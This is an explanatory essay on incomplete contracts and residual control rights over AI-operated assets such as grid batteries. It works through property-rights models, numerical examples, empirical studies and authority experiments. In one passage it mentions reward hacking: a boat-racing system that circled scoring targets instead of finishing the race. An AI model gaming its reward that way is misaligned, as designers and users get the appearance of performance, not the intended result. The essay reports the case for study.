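# Incomplete contracts and residual control rights over AI-operated assets

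## Gaps in contracts and the right to decide in them

An incomplete contract does not settle what the parties must do in every situation that may arise. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, and since the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore have built property-rights theory on that fact. Someone has to decide in the situations a contract leaves open. In the theory, the right to decide gives its holder bargaining power, which changes how much everyone who works with an asset is willing to invest. The theory began as an explanation of why companies buy one another. It is also relevant to AI-operated assets, meaning infrastructure, code or data whose day-to-day use an AI system largely decides. These systems also act in situations their instructions don't cover, often within seconds, and people tend to ask only afterwards who had the right to decide.

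### A battery at the price cap

A large grid battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Australia's National Electricity Market dispatches power in five-minute intervals, and many battery owners there leave the bidding to software. On the evening of 21 June 2026, the price in South Australia twice hit the market's cap of AU$20,300 per megawatt-hour. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026) reports that these high prices had not been forecast. Cold weather had raised demand, the wind had almost stopped, network limits restricted imports, and batteries were withdrawing capacity as they ran out of charge.

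The region's 15 big batteries had very different results. Heynes (2026), in *'Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time'*, reported that Mannum took in an estimated AU$151,740 while Templers lost AU$35,410. Templers and one other battery were buying power to charge while the price was at the cap, the highest the market allows. Sahand Karimi, whose company OptiGrid sells battery-trading software, told Heynes that a program forecasting a price spike later in the evening may bid to charge at almost any price so that the battery is full in time. If the spike comes early, the battery buys at the spike price. Karimi also named more benign causes, such as an order from the market operator or the lag between one five-minute interval and the next.

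Suppose the first explanation holds for a utility's battery, and an outside company's AI system places the bids. JD Supra's *Managing Performance Risk in Battery Energy Storage Projects* explains that storage agreements usually set limits on capacity, state of charge, daily cycles, charging rate and efficiency. The AI system has kept within all of these limits and followed its instruction to have the battery full before the evening peak. Nobody wrote down what it should do if the price reached the cap while the battery was still charging.

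The utility might now want to switch the software off and bid by hand. The supplier might object, as Karimi does in Energy-Storage.News' *at least six months ahead of go live*, that turning an optimiser off and on again is a poor way to run a battery. The market operator can overrule them both. In November 2025, it stopped the Torrens Island battery from charging for most of the day on two days because grid demand had fallen too low for the system to be secure.

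### Why contracts have gaps

The simplest reason for these gaps is that people do not foresee everything. The Torrens Island case is an example. The market's rules provide for compensation when the operator overrides a plant, but their drafters had conventional generators in mind. The formula multiplies the change in energy output by a benchmark price taken from the upper end of the past year's prices. For a battery that only missed its cheapest hour of charging, the result can be far more than the loss. According to figures in Energy-Storage.News' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* (2025), the owner lost AU$5,354 on the first day and could claim up to AU$37,895, about seven times as much, though payment is not guaranteed.

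Planning for every contingency also costs money. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Even this seemingly complete agreement has gaps, since the parties surely do not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. They could have written in these exceptions and a hundred others, but at some point another clause costs more to think of, draft and enforce than it is worth. Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a court fill it.

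Both parties to a contract can observe some facts that no court can verify. A mine and its customer may both know what it costs to dig a tonne of coal, but a clause that ties the price to that cost is of little use if neither can prove the figure to a judge. AI systems seem likely to create more such facts. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. If this one person's judgement is roughly right, a utility may not know why its own battery was buying power. That problem goes beyond economists' standard models, which assume that both sides can at least observe what the contract leaves out.

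*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that state regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' growing use of AI. The state's Public Service Commission will require each utility to report on its AI use twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). Half-yearly reports are unlikely to settle a dispute about a single five-minute interval, for which the parties would need a log that a third party can read.

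### What ownership means

In the summer of 1983, Grossman and Hart were trying to work out why one firm would buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. They first thought the answer was authority, since an employer can tell an employee what to do. But a customer also has a kind of authority if its contract lets it choose how many units to buy at prices fixed in advance. According to Hart's (2017) *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, they resolved this by no longer assuming that the contract covered everything. An incomplete contract raises the question of who may decide what it leaves out. Grossman and Hart used the term "residual control right" for the right to decide how an asset is used wherever contract and law leave its use open, and they proposed that ownership consists of this right.

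Hart's definition of ownership differs from the everyday one, which has more to do with title deeds and profits. In a tolling agreement, as the research firm Modo Energy (2024) describes it, a trading company guarantees a battery's owner a fixed payment in return for complete control of the trading. The trader makes nearly all the daily decisions and bears the trading risk. By Hart's definition the owner still owns the battery, because the contract specifies only who trades, and the owner decides on any use the agreement does not cover. The definition also implies that ownership would not matter if contracts were complete, because there would be nothing left to decide.

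### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart illustrates the theory with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. Such pairs exist, and their relationships can last for decades. The two sign a long-term contract on the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and purity is hard to define in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it.

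The parties can renegotiate, but the mine's owner can ask a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because hauling coal from anywhere else would cost the plant a great deal. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a partner's sunk investment to demand better terms. The plant's choice of site is a relationship-specific investment, meaning money or effort worth much more with one partner than with any other.

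*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on trade between AI agents, illustrates the loss with a numerical example. A supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, for a net gain of $4,000. But the parties settle the price after the supplier has spent the money, and the adapted product is useless to anyone else, so the customer can offer next to nothing. Even if the two split the extra $12,000 evenly, the supplier would recover only $6,000 of the $8,000. A supplier who expects this does not adapt the product, and the $4,000 gain is lost.

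The power plant also anticipates hold-up. It may be unable to write a contract that prevents it, but it can avoid depending on one mine, for instance by building at an equal distance from several mines and paying more for transport. In the theory's basic models, this is the only kind of waste. The later bargaining over ash always ends in an efficient deal, but the plant has already built in the wrong place because it expected that bargaining.

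One remedy is for the plant's owner to buy the mine before building next door. The owner then holds the residual control right over the mine and can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. This removes the threat that made it unsafe to build there.

Buying the mine can, however, weaken its manager's incentive to improve it. Suppose she used to own the mine, stays on as an employee, and has an idea for running it more efficiently. As owner she could have carried out the idea and kept the gains. Now she needs permission, and her boss can demand a share of the gains for giving it. Because she can foresee this, she has less reason to look for ideas. Whether the plant should buy the mine depends on which loss is bigger, the one from the plant's distorted investment without the purchase or the one from the manager's with it. Grossman and Hart's formal model compares the two. The mine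 could also buy the plant, which would give the manager all the control and reverse the distortion.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the contract must be unable to cover some part of the investment, such as whether the plant installs a boiler that burns this mine's coal well. If a court could check the whole investment, the mine could contract for it by paying the plant up front to build next door. Second, the plant must be able to replace the mine's manager. If she is an indispensable party, meaning that the mine yields little without her whoever owns it, she can ask for a huge raise before she agrees to dig the low-ash coal, and the plant will gain very little from buying the mine.

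Battery warranties can have a gap like the one for high-ash coal. Energy-Storage.News' *Are conventional BESS degradation guarantees restricting asset value?* describes a project whose owner expects to sell mainly frequency services, for which the battery rests at about half charge. A few years later, it is more profitable to buy power when it is cheap and sell it when prices are high, which requires the battery to sit nearly full for long periods. If the warranty was written for the first use, the owner must ask the warrantor for new terms after the battery has been installed.

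### Who could hold the right, and over what

An AI-operated asset usually involves more than the two parties in Hart's story. The deployer is the person or organization that puts the AI system to work on the asset, like the utility with its battery. The provider supplies the AI model or agent. If the agent acts inside an online service or computing environment, there is also a platform, the company that runs that service or environment and can often admit the agent or shut it out. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the property-rights model to this situation and compares control by the platform, control by the user, and an arrangement built around certified agents. Governments and public bodies can also hold the right to decide, as the market operator did at Torrens Island.

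The AI system has no legal title to anything, but it decides what happens in gaps in the contract until someone steps in. Economists describe such situations by distinguishing formal authority, the recognized right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

The kind of asset matters too. Infrastructure such as a battery can do only one thing at a time, so choosing one use rules out the others, and whoever has physical access can usually enforce the choice. Code is easy to copy and change, and an agent that maintains it may alter thousands of lines before anyone looks. Data causes trouble mostly through uses that nobody foresaw when it was collected, and several parties can plausibly claim the right to decide on those uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three such parties: the firm that holds the data, the individual the data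 is about, and an intermediary between them.

An AI model is hard to classify in Hart's theory. The theory distinguishes non-human assets, which can be owned, from people. A model does work like the mine manager's, but it is an asset, and its provider usually owns it. A utility that owns its battery but rents the only model able to run it well is therefore in much the same position as a power plant that has bought the mine but cannot replace the manager.

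### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Instructions to an AI system have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, made this comparison for the reward function, the formula that sets how much each action is worth to a learning system in each situation. Designers want the formula to be right in every situation, but in practice it is right in the ones they thought about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable, as economists regard gaps in contracts, and they match the causes of these failures one by one with the causes of gaps in contracts.

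| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are misspecified |
|---|---|
| People cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot think of every side effect |
| Thinking terms through and drafting them is costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Some facts defy description, or proof to an enforcer | Some learning problems defy known techniques |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The robot's reward covers only the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk around it. Her contract has the same gap, but law and custom fill it with an implied term. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or just feel bad about it. Hadfield-Menell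 and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some comparable way of consulting norms outside their reward function. A fixed rule such as "disturb nothing" would not work, because the boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case the vase would not matter. The battery that charged at the cap had a similar gap in its instruction. A human trader with the same instruction would probably have assumed that it did not apply at absurd prices.

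Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote their paper in 2018, before companies deployed agents that take instructions in ordinary language. Such agents fill in many implied terms without being told, and most would presumably avoid breaking the vase in the paper's example. This makes gaps less dangerous, but it doesn't settle whose interpretation counts when the deployer and the provider would fill a gap differently.

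The parallel between reward functions and contracts is also weak in a way that matters for ownership. Nobody bargains with a robot over its reward, so the strategic reasons for leaving things out of a contract, such as not mentioning a risk because doing so would reveal private information, carry over poorly. A human agent has her own interests, whereas an AI system starts with the goal its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a conflict of interest can still arise once the stated goal and the intended one diverge, and they liken giving a system its designer's full objective to selling it the firm. But hold-up requires someone who has sunk money or effort into a relationship and would have invested less on worse terms. The box-carrying robot has sunk nothing, though the people and companies around an AI system have. A utility may have rebuilt its control room around one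 supplier's software, and the supplier may have spent a year fitting its model to that utility's batteries, so each can hold up the other.

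## How ownership changes what people invest

The utility and its software supplier both know, before they spend anything, that each can hold the other up. How much each then spends depends partly on who owns the battery. Grossman and Hart modelled this effect for two firms in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and Moore extended the model to any number of people and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). With two parties and one asset, the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

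### The steps of the model

The parties first settle who will own the asset, and one may pay the other for it. Each then makes investments that no contract can specify. For example, an engineer decides how much effort to put into learning how a particular battery ages, and no court could tell how much she put in. Later, once everyone can see the best use of the asset, the parties bargain over a new contract for that use. Finally, they carry out the deal and divide the surplus as agreed.

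Ownership matters when the parties bargain. If the talks fail, the owner keeps the asset and can use it alone or with a substitute partner, while the other party goes without it. In Hart and Moore's version, the owner's only power is to exclude others from the asset. A party's fallback is what it gets if bargaining fails. The parties in the model always reach a deal, because a deal is worth more than their fallbacks, but the fallbacks determine how they split the proceeds. A party with a good fallback keeps more of what its investment earns, so it invests more.

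The model rests on some strong assumptions. Bargaining is efficient, so the parties always agree on the deal that is worth the most in total. They have the same information, including what each has invested. Nobody is short of money, so whoever would make the best owner can afford to buy the asset at the start. The parties also split the gains equally, so each gets its own fallback plus half of what the deal adds beyond the two fallbacks combined.

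As with the power plant and the mine, ownership directly changes only how the proceeds are divided, which in turn changes what people invest beforehand. Hart and Moore point out that ownership would not matter if nobody had anything to invest.

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007), a survey of research on why firms buy their suppliers and distributors, derives a rule from a model of this kind. A party keeps investing until the cost of one more unit equals the average of what that unit adds to the deal and what it adds to the party's own fallback. A relationship-specific investment adds less to the fallback than to the deal, so the average is lower than the unit's full value and the party invests too little.

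### A worked example

Suppose that a deployer invests x and an AI provider invests y in an asset such as the battery. The deployer might be training operators and measuring how the battery behaves, while the provider fits its model to the site. All the numbers here are illustrative. Together the two investments produce 10x + 6y. They cost x²/2 and y²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The net value is

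10x + 6y − x²/2 − y²/2.

An extra unit of x adds 10 and costs about x, so it is worth investing until x = 10. By the same reasoning, y should be 6. These investments produce 100 + 36 = 136 and cost 50 + 18 = 68, which leaves a net value of 68, the highest that any choice of x and y can give.

A complete contract could require these investments. Without one, the outcome depends on who owns the asset, leaving aside the objection that cleverer contracts can make ownership irrelevant. Assume an owner's fallback is 60% of the value of its own investment, and a non-owner's is zero. A deployer that owned the battery could, for instance, bid by hand or hire another company's software, and would keep 6x of the 10x that its preparations are worth.

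If the deployer owns the asset, a deal adds 10x + 6y − 6x to the fallbacks, and each side gets half of that. Before costs, the deployer receives

6x + ½(10x + 6y − 6x) = 8x + 3y,

and the provider receives

½(10x + 6y − 6x) = 2x + 3y.

The deployer keeps 8 from each unit of x, so it stops at x = 8. The provider keeps only 3 of the 6 that each unit of y produces, so it stops at y = 3. The investments produce 80 + 18 = 98 and cost 32 + 4.5 = 36.5, so the net value is 61.5.

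If the provider owns the asset, its fallback is 60% of 6y, or 3.6y. It receives

3.6y + ½(10x + 6y − 3.6y) = 5x + 4.8y,

and the deployer receives

½(10x + 6y − 3.6y) = 5x + 1.2y.

Now x = 5 and y = 4.8. The investments produce 50 + 28.8 = 78.8 and cost 12.5 + 11.52 = 24.02, for a net value of about 54.8.

The parties could also own the asset jointly, with each able to veto any use of it. Neither could then use it alone, so both fallbacks would be zero and each party would receive ½(10x + 6y) = 5x + 3y. The deployer would invest 5 and the provider 3. These investments would produce 68 and cost 17, leaving a net value of 51.

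| Arrangement | x | y | Net value | Deployer's part, after costs | Provider's part, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 6 | 68 | depends on the contract | depends on the contract |
| Deployer owns | 8 | 3 | 61.5 | 41.0 | 20.5 |
| Provider owns | 5 | 4.8 | 54.8 | 18.3 | 36.5 |
| Joint ownership, mutual vetoes | 5 | 3 | 51 | 21.5 | 29.5 |

With these cost curves, a party that invests too little reduces net value by half the square of its shortfall. When the deployer owns the asset, it invests 2 units too few and the provider invests 3 too few, so the total loss is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. When the provider owns it, the deployer invests 5 units too few, which alone reduces net value by 12.5. Because losses grow with the square of the shortfall, the worst arrangements are those that badly discourage an important investment.

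The table also shows why the model has to assume that the parties have enough money to buy the asset. Suppose the provider owns it initially. The deployer would gain 22.7 from becoming the owner and the provider would lose 16.0, so both would gain from a sale at any price between those figures. But if the deployer could raise only 10, the provider would keep the asset and the extra 6.7 of value would not be created.

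### When the owner depends on the provider's AI

Now suppose that the deployer owns the asset but gradually loses the ability to run it without the provider's AI. The operators who used to bid by hand have left, say, and the control room works only with this provider's software. The deployer's fallback drops from 60% of the value of its investment to 10%, or from 6x to x. It now receives

x + ½(10x + 6y − x) = 5.5x + 3y.

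The deployer cuts its investment from 8 to 5.5, while the provider still invests 3. The investments produce 55 + 18 = 73 and cost 15.125 + 4.5 = 19.625, so the net value falls to 53.4, below the 54.8 under provider ownership. The deployer still holds title, but the advantage of deployer ownership over a system of mutual vetoes has fallen from 10.5 to 2.4.

Restoring the fallback would recover about 8.1 of net value, so the two parties together should pay no more than that for it, for instance to keep a second supplier's software ready. Without the fallback, the deployer's share of the value has fallen from 41.0 to 24.1, while the provider's has risen from 20.5 to about 29.3. A provider in this position profits from its customer's dependence even though that dependence reduces the total, so it has little reason to offer to restore the fallback. The deployer alone would pay up to 16.9 to recover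 it, which is more than the recovery adds to the total.

If a deployer lost its fallback suddenly, after investing 8, the net value that year would still be 61.5, because the investments would already be in place and the parties would still strike an efficient deal. The deployer's share, however, would fall from 41 to 21. The waste would appear in the next round, when the deployer invested less, so a utility could look at a year of healthy battery revenue and miss the damage.

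With these numbers, deployer ownership beats provider ownership as long as the deployer's fallback is above about 16% of the value of its investment. Improvements add the most value when the fallback is weak. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds 2.1 to net value, compared with 1.1 for raising it from 50% to 60%.

If the dependence were instead mutual, a provider that owned the battery would also have a fallback of only 10%, perhaps because only the utility's staff can keep the battery connected and safe. Provider ownership would then yield 51.9, deployer ownership 53.4 and mutual vetoes 51, so who owns the battery matters little when neither side can do much without the other.

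### Rules for choosing an owner

Hart and Moore proved that control should go to the people whose uncontractible investments matter most. If only one person has an investment to make, that person should own every asset involved. In the worked example, both parties invest, but a unit of the deployer's investment is worth 10 and a unit of the provider's is worth only 6, so the deployer is the better owner when their fallbacks are equally good.

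Another rule is that an indispensable party should own the asset, even if it invests nothing. Hart and Moore illustrate this with a luxury yacht, a chef, a skipper and a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to the tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the tycoon's agreement to earn anything from it. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the 100 it costs to learn the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because the skipper is easy to replace. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

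The chef would also learn if the chef owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100, perhaps on studying the local islands, to add another 240 to the tycoon's enjoyment. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would face the same three-way split and would not study. Both invest only if the tycoon owns it. Everyone has to reach agreement with the tycoon anyway, so giving the yacht to someone else only adds another person who must agree.

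If no other company's AI model can run the battery, the provider is close to indispensable, and Hart and Moore's model then favours giving it the battery. In the example, provider ownership is the better choice once the deployer's fallback has fallen to 10%. But transferring the battery gains only 1.4, while making the provider replaceable again gains 8.1. Hart and Moore take it as given who is indispensable. A deployer can often make the provider replaceable, and should do so here if that costs less than 6.7 more than transferring the battery.

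Hart and Moore also note an exception when people choose what kind of skill to acquire as well as how much. Someone who has to deal with an indispensable owner may learn skills that are useful only with that owner instead of skills worth more to the whole group. For example, a utility's engineers might become expert in one provider's tools and learn little about the battery itself. In that case, someone who is not indispensable may be a better owner of the asset.

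Complementary assets, meaning assets that are useless apart, should have the same owner. For example, if the skipper owned the yacht's hull and the chef owned its galley, the tycoon would need an agreement with each of them before planning a season of parties. With a single owner, the tycoon needs only one agreement, and nobody's incentive gets worse. In the University of Oslo's *Lecture 5. Incomplete Contracts*, a printer owns a press and a publisher owns a publishing business, and neither asset can produce anything without the other. Separate ownership then leaves both owners with a fallback of zero, as the mutual vetoes do in the worked example.

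A battery and the only software interface that can operate it are complementary in this sense, as are a dataset and the only key that decrypts it. The rule implies that splitting ownership of such a pair is wasteful, but it does not settle which party should own both. That depends on whose investment matters more and who is indispensable. According to the lecture notes, an investment in tailoring one's work to the other side's technology may add nothing to the investor's own fallback, or may even reduce it. In that case, owning the assets gives the investor no extra reason to make the investment.

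Hart and Moore's rule against mutual vetoes needs more care when applied to code and data. They assume that people invest in their own skills, which they take with them when they leave. In a footnote, they give the contrary case of two people who build a physical asset to sell. If one of them owned it outright, the other would get nothing from the sale and would have no reason to help, so joint ownership might be better. Much of the work that goes into code and data is like this. When a deployer spends months correcting the labels in a dataset, the owner can use the improved dataset without the deployer. The figure of 51 for mutual vetoes would therefore be a poor guide to a jointly built dataset.

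Hart and Moore favour majority voting over individual vetoes when a group is collectively important but can spare a few of its members. They also find that unrelated assets should have separate owners, because common ownership would only add people to the bargaining. For example, a shared AI provider is no reason to put a city's traffic model and its hospital records under one person's control.

The model fits organizations less well than individuals. Holmström (1999) argues in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The deployer in the worked example is probably a company, and the engineer who studies its battery will not own the battery under any of the arrangements. In Hart and Moore's model, employees like her take into account who will control their access to the asset later when they decide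 how much to invest. But the single number x does not show the bargaining between her and the utility. A utility that owns its battery but never rewards her for understanding it may get no more investment than one that rents.

### Field tests

The theory is hard to test directly, because researchers usually cannot observe investments that a court cannot verify. Economists have instead looked at whether firms own their suppliers or distributors when the theory implies that they should. The main rival theory is Oliver Williamson's transaction-cost economics, which treats a merger mainly as a way to avoid haggling and hold-up. Under Williamson's theory, a merger should become more likely when either side has made relationship-specific investments, whereas in property-rights theory the effect depends on which side makes them.

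Many of the older findings fit both theories. One concerns Hart's example of a power plant beside a coal mine. A 1985 study by Joskow, included in Lafontaine and Slade's survey, found that common ownership of mine and plant was more likely when the plant stood at the mouth of the mine. Both theories can explain this, so the finding does little to help choose between them.

Woodruff (2002), in *Non-contractible investments and vertical integration in the Mexican footwear industry*, compared shoe manufacturers at a single point in time and estimated what made them more likely to own the shops that sold their shoes. When fashions change often, a retailer's feel for what customers will want is worth more, and no contract can require it. If Hart and his colleagues are right, manufacturers should then be less likely to own the shops. Woodruff found this, and the effect was statistically significant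 at the 5% level. Lafontaine and Slade list seven studies of how specialized skills and knowledge affect vertical integration, and this is the only one in which they made it less likely.

Fashion does not always have that effect. In Hanson's 1995 study of clothing manufacturers and their suppliers, which Lafontaine and Slade also cover, the two were more often under common ownership when styles changed frequently. One could reconcile the results by supposing that the manufacturer has to read the market in one case and the retailer in the other. That explanation is plausible but easy to construct after the fact, and it shows how much the prediction depends on correctly identifying whose investment matters.

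Acemoglu, Griffith and colleagues (2010), in *Vertical Integration and Technology*, ran a much larger test, using data on 46,392 UK manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2001. For every product a firm made and every input to that product, they checked whether the firm owned a plant that could make the input. The firm owned such a plant in about 0.9% of the 2,973,008 combinations of firm, product and input. As a stand-in for investments that contracts cannot fix, they used each industry's research and development spending as a share of its value added.

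As the theory predicts, firms were more likely to own a plant that made the input when their own industry was research-intensive, and less likely when the supplying industry was. For an average input, which made up about 1% of the producer's costs, these differences were tiny. For inputs that made up about 20% of costs, an increase of one standard deviation in the supplying industry's research intensity lowered the probability of common ownership by almost 2 percentage points. The same increase in the producer's industry raised it by about 1.4 points.

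The supplier side of this pattern held up when Acemoglu and colleagues compared different inputs within the same firm. On the producer's side, the effect for an average input was no longer statistically significant, though it remained for inputs that made up a large share of costs. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and that owning a plant may itself change how much a firm spends on research. They tried to address this by using research intensity in the same industries in the United States to predict the British figures, and got broadly similar results. Their data also do not show which manager within a merged firm holds the residual control right.

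Lafontaine and Slade judge the evidence to be mixed. Where the two theories disagree, studies of manufacturers and their suppliers mostly support transaction costs, while studies of manufacturers and retailers, or of franchises, fit property rights much better. In franchising, a chain is less likely to own an outlet itself when the local operator's effort matters more to sales. It seems reasonable to trust property rights theory most when the party without the asset has to contribute judgement or local knowledge, as many deployers probably do. But these studies measured who owned what, not how much value the wrong owner destroys, so they don't support particular figures like the 8.1 in the worked example.

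### What the model leaves out

In the model, the parties always agree on the best use of the asset before it is too late. When a battery trades in five-minute intervals, there may not be time for that. If the utility and the provider disagree about whether to stop charging at the price cap, whoever controls the battery during those five minutes decides, and there may be nothing left to negotiate afterwards. The quality of that decision then matters directly, but it isn't part of the model.

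The example gives a rough idea of how much is lost when bargaining breaks down. If the investments stay the same but the talks fail, each side gets only its fallback. Under deployer ownership with the 60% fallback, the parties lose 50 of the 98 that they could have produced. With mutual vetoes they lose all 68. Hart and Moore concluded that a small chance of any given agreement falling through would favour much the same rules, because control by an indispensable party and common ownership of complementary assets both reduce the number of agreements needed. They did not work this out formally, and they left the case in which the parties have different information to later research. That case is likely to be common when only the provider can see why its system acted.

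The model also includes only the gains and losses of the people who bargain. Suppose each unit of the deployer's investment allows more aggressive trading, which does 3 of harm to other electricity users. Under deployer ownership, x = 8, so the harm is 24 and the value to society is 61.5 − 24 = 37.5. Under provider ownership, x = 5, so the harm is 15 and the value to society is 39.8. Provider ownership is now better for society, but the deployer and the provider would still choose deployer ownership because neither pays for the harm. Hart and Moore recognize that hold-up can be useful when people would otherwise invest too much. They also conclude that outsiders should have no control rights, but by outsiders they mean people with no economic connection to the parties. That definition excludes households that could lose power because of how a battery trades, and the case for giving a regulator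 or market operator the authority to intervene lies largely outside the model.

Safety counts in the model only to the extent that it adds enough value to cover its cost. If keeping a crew able to run the battery by hand costs 10 and adds 8.1 to net value, the better choice under the model is to let the crew go. A utility or its regulator might still want to keep the crew to take over when the software does something dangerous, because the damage from a rare failure may fall mostly on other people or be too uncertain to price. Similarly, either party may invest too little in testing and record-keeping, even under the ownership arrangement with the highest net value. An organization that cares about safety for its own sake therefore has to set a separate minimum for such work, whoever owns the asset.

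## Finding who can act when the contract is silent

If the electricity price hits the cap while a battery is charging, the utility that owns the battery may have less than five minutes to step in. Its right to decide is of little use if the one operator on shift can't log in or can't tell whether the software is making a mistake. Before allocating control over such an asset, it helps to find out who would be able to exercise that control.

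### Mapping control

The first step is to list the decisions that the contract leaves open. Its drafters could only write down what they had thought of, so better sources than the contract are incident records, alarms that staff settled by telephone, hurried changes to the AI system's instructions, and changes since the parties signed, such as a new use for the asset.

For each decision, the deployer then asks four questions:

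1. Who may take it, under the contract, the law or the organization's own rules?
2. Who can take it in time, counting from the first warning until the asset responds?
3. Who would understand it, with the information available at that moment?
4. Who could reverse it, at what cost, and for how long afterwards?

Each answer should name a role and an hour of the day, because "the utility" doesn't identify who can log in at two in the morning. "Nobody" is an acceptable answer, and often the most useful one. A person's right to make a decision is weak if that person is missing from the other three answers.

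### Why the boss approves

Formal authority is the right to decide. Speed, understanding and the ability to reverse a decision all contribute to real authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. A principal and an agent, such as a head office and a division manager, must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Each can work to find out what the projects would yield. They prefer different projects, though each gets something from the other's favourite. At least one project is so bad that neither wants to pick without knowing more.

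If the principal holds formal authority and learns the payoffs, she picks the option she prefers. If she learns nothing, she approves any proposal the agent makes, because she would otherwise have to guess or do nothing. The agent then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time. A night operator who cannot see why the software is buying power is in much the same position as the uninformed principal, and leaves the software running because switching it off might be worse.

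Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with more subordinates learns less about each one and approves more of what they propose. Urgency has a similar effect because the project earns nothing while she checks it, so when the opportunity is short-lived, she checks briefly or not at all. If the agent may act first and the principal can stop him only at some expense, she accepts any mistake that costs her less than stopping him would.

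The principal can check more, but this can weaken the agent's incentive to find anything out. In the model, he works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is the value to him of his favourite project and E is the probability that the principal learns the payoffs herself. A higher E makes her more likely to intervene, so his own research is worth less to him.

For example, suppose b is 1 and the effort needed to learn the payoffs with probability e reduces the agent's utility by e²/2. He then chooses e = 1 − E. If the principal learns the payoffs 20% of the time, the agent learns them 80% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them knows is 84%. If she raises her probability to 60%, his falls to 40%, and the chance that at least one of them knows falls to 76%.

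She may gain or lose from this, depending on how closely their interests align. If his favourite project is worth 90% as much to her as her own, her expected payoff falls from about 78% to 74% of the maximum, before subtracting the cost of checking. If it is worth half as much, her payoff rises from 52% to 68%.

Aghion and Tirole confine the result to decisions where nobody knows the right action beforehand. Everyone knows that embezzlement is wrong, and closer monitoring makes it rarer. By the same logic, a utility can check constantly that its battery stays within agreed limits without discouraging anyone from useful research. Second-guessing the bids themselves does risk discouraging research. The software will work the same way regardless, but the supplier's engineers may see little point in studying the site if the utility overrides their work most evenings.

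Suppliers may also explain less. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the principal's withholds information that she could use to overrule him. A supplier may therefore give thin explanations more because the customer could use good ones to overrule it than because the AI system is hard to explain.

### What people did in the laboratory

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a computer game and ran it with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards, most of them worthless. One card paid the principal the most and another paid the agent the most, 40 points in each case. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to the agent for that round. Each then paid for some probability of seeing where the good cards were.

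When principals held the right to choose, uninformed ones followed the agent's recommendation 94.1% of the time, almost exactly as the theory predicts, and informed ones always took their own best card.

They were much less willing to give the right away. In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, nearly as much as her own, so a principal interested only in money should always have delegated. Principals delegated in 35.5% and 42.7% of cases, and those who did earned 30.4% and 44.5% more than those who didn't. Because principals chose whether to delegate, these gaps may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. But Fehr and colleagues also asked what effort each principal expected from the agent. Given those expectations, keeping control was the less profitable choice in 68% of cases in one version and 92% in the other, assuming the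 principal would have searched sensibly after delegating.

Practice helped somewhat, but in a 50-round version with a stronger reason to delegate, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds. Fehr and colleagues think that people dislike being overruled, since principals were less likely to delegate in the round after an agent ignored their information.

The players without the right to choose are at least as relevant to a control room as those who had it. Between 30% and 50% of them made no effort, although a little effort had very little downside and was almost always worth it. The players with the right to choose searched harder than the theory predicts. We can infer little from a card game with students about how large these effects would be among grid operators, but the results are a reason to check whether people who have lost the final say still prepare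 for the moments when they might need it.

### When an AI system has the final say

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replaced the principal's own research with an AI system that finds the organization's best option with a known probability and otherwise finds nothing. A human also studies the options, which takes effort. If the AI has final authority, the human's work affects the decision only when the AI finds nothing, so the human has less reason to do it. Athey and colleagues describe this danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

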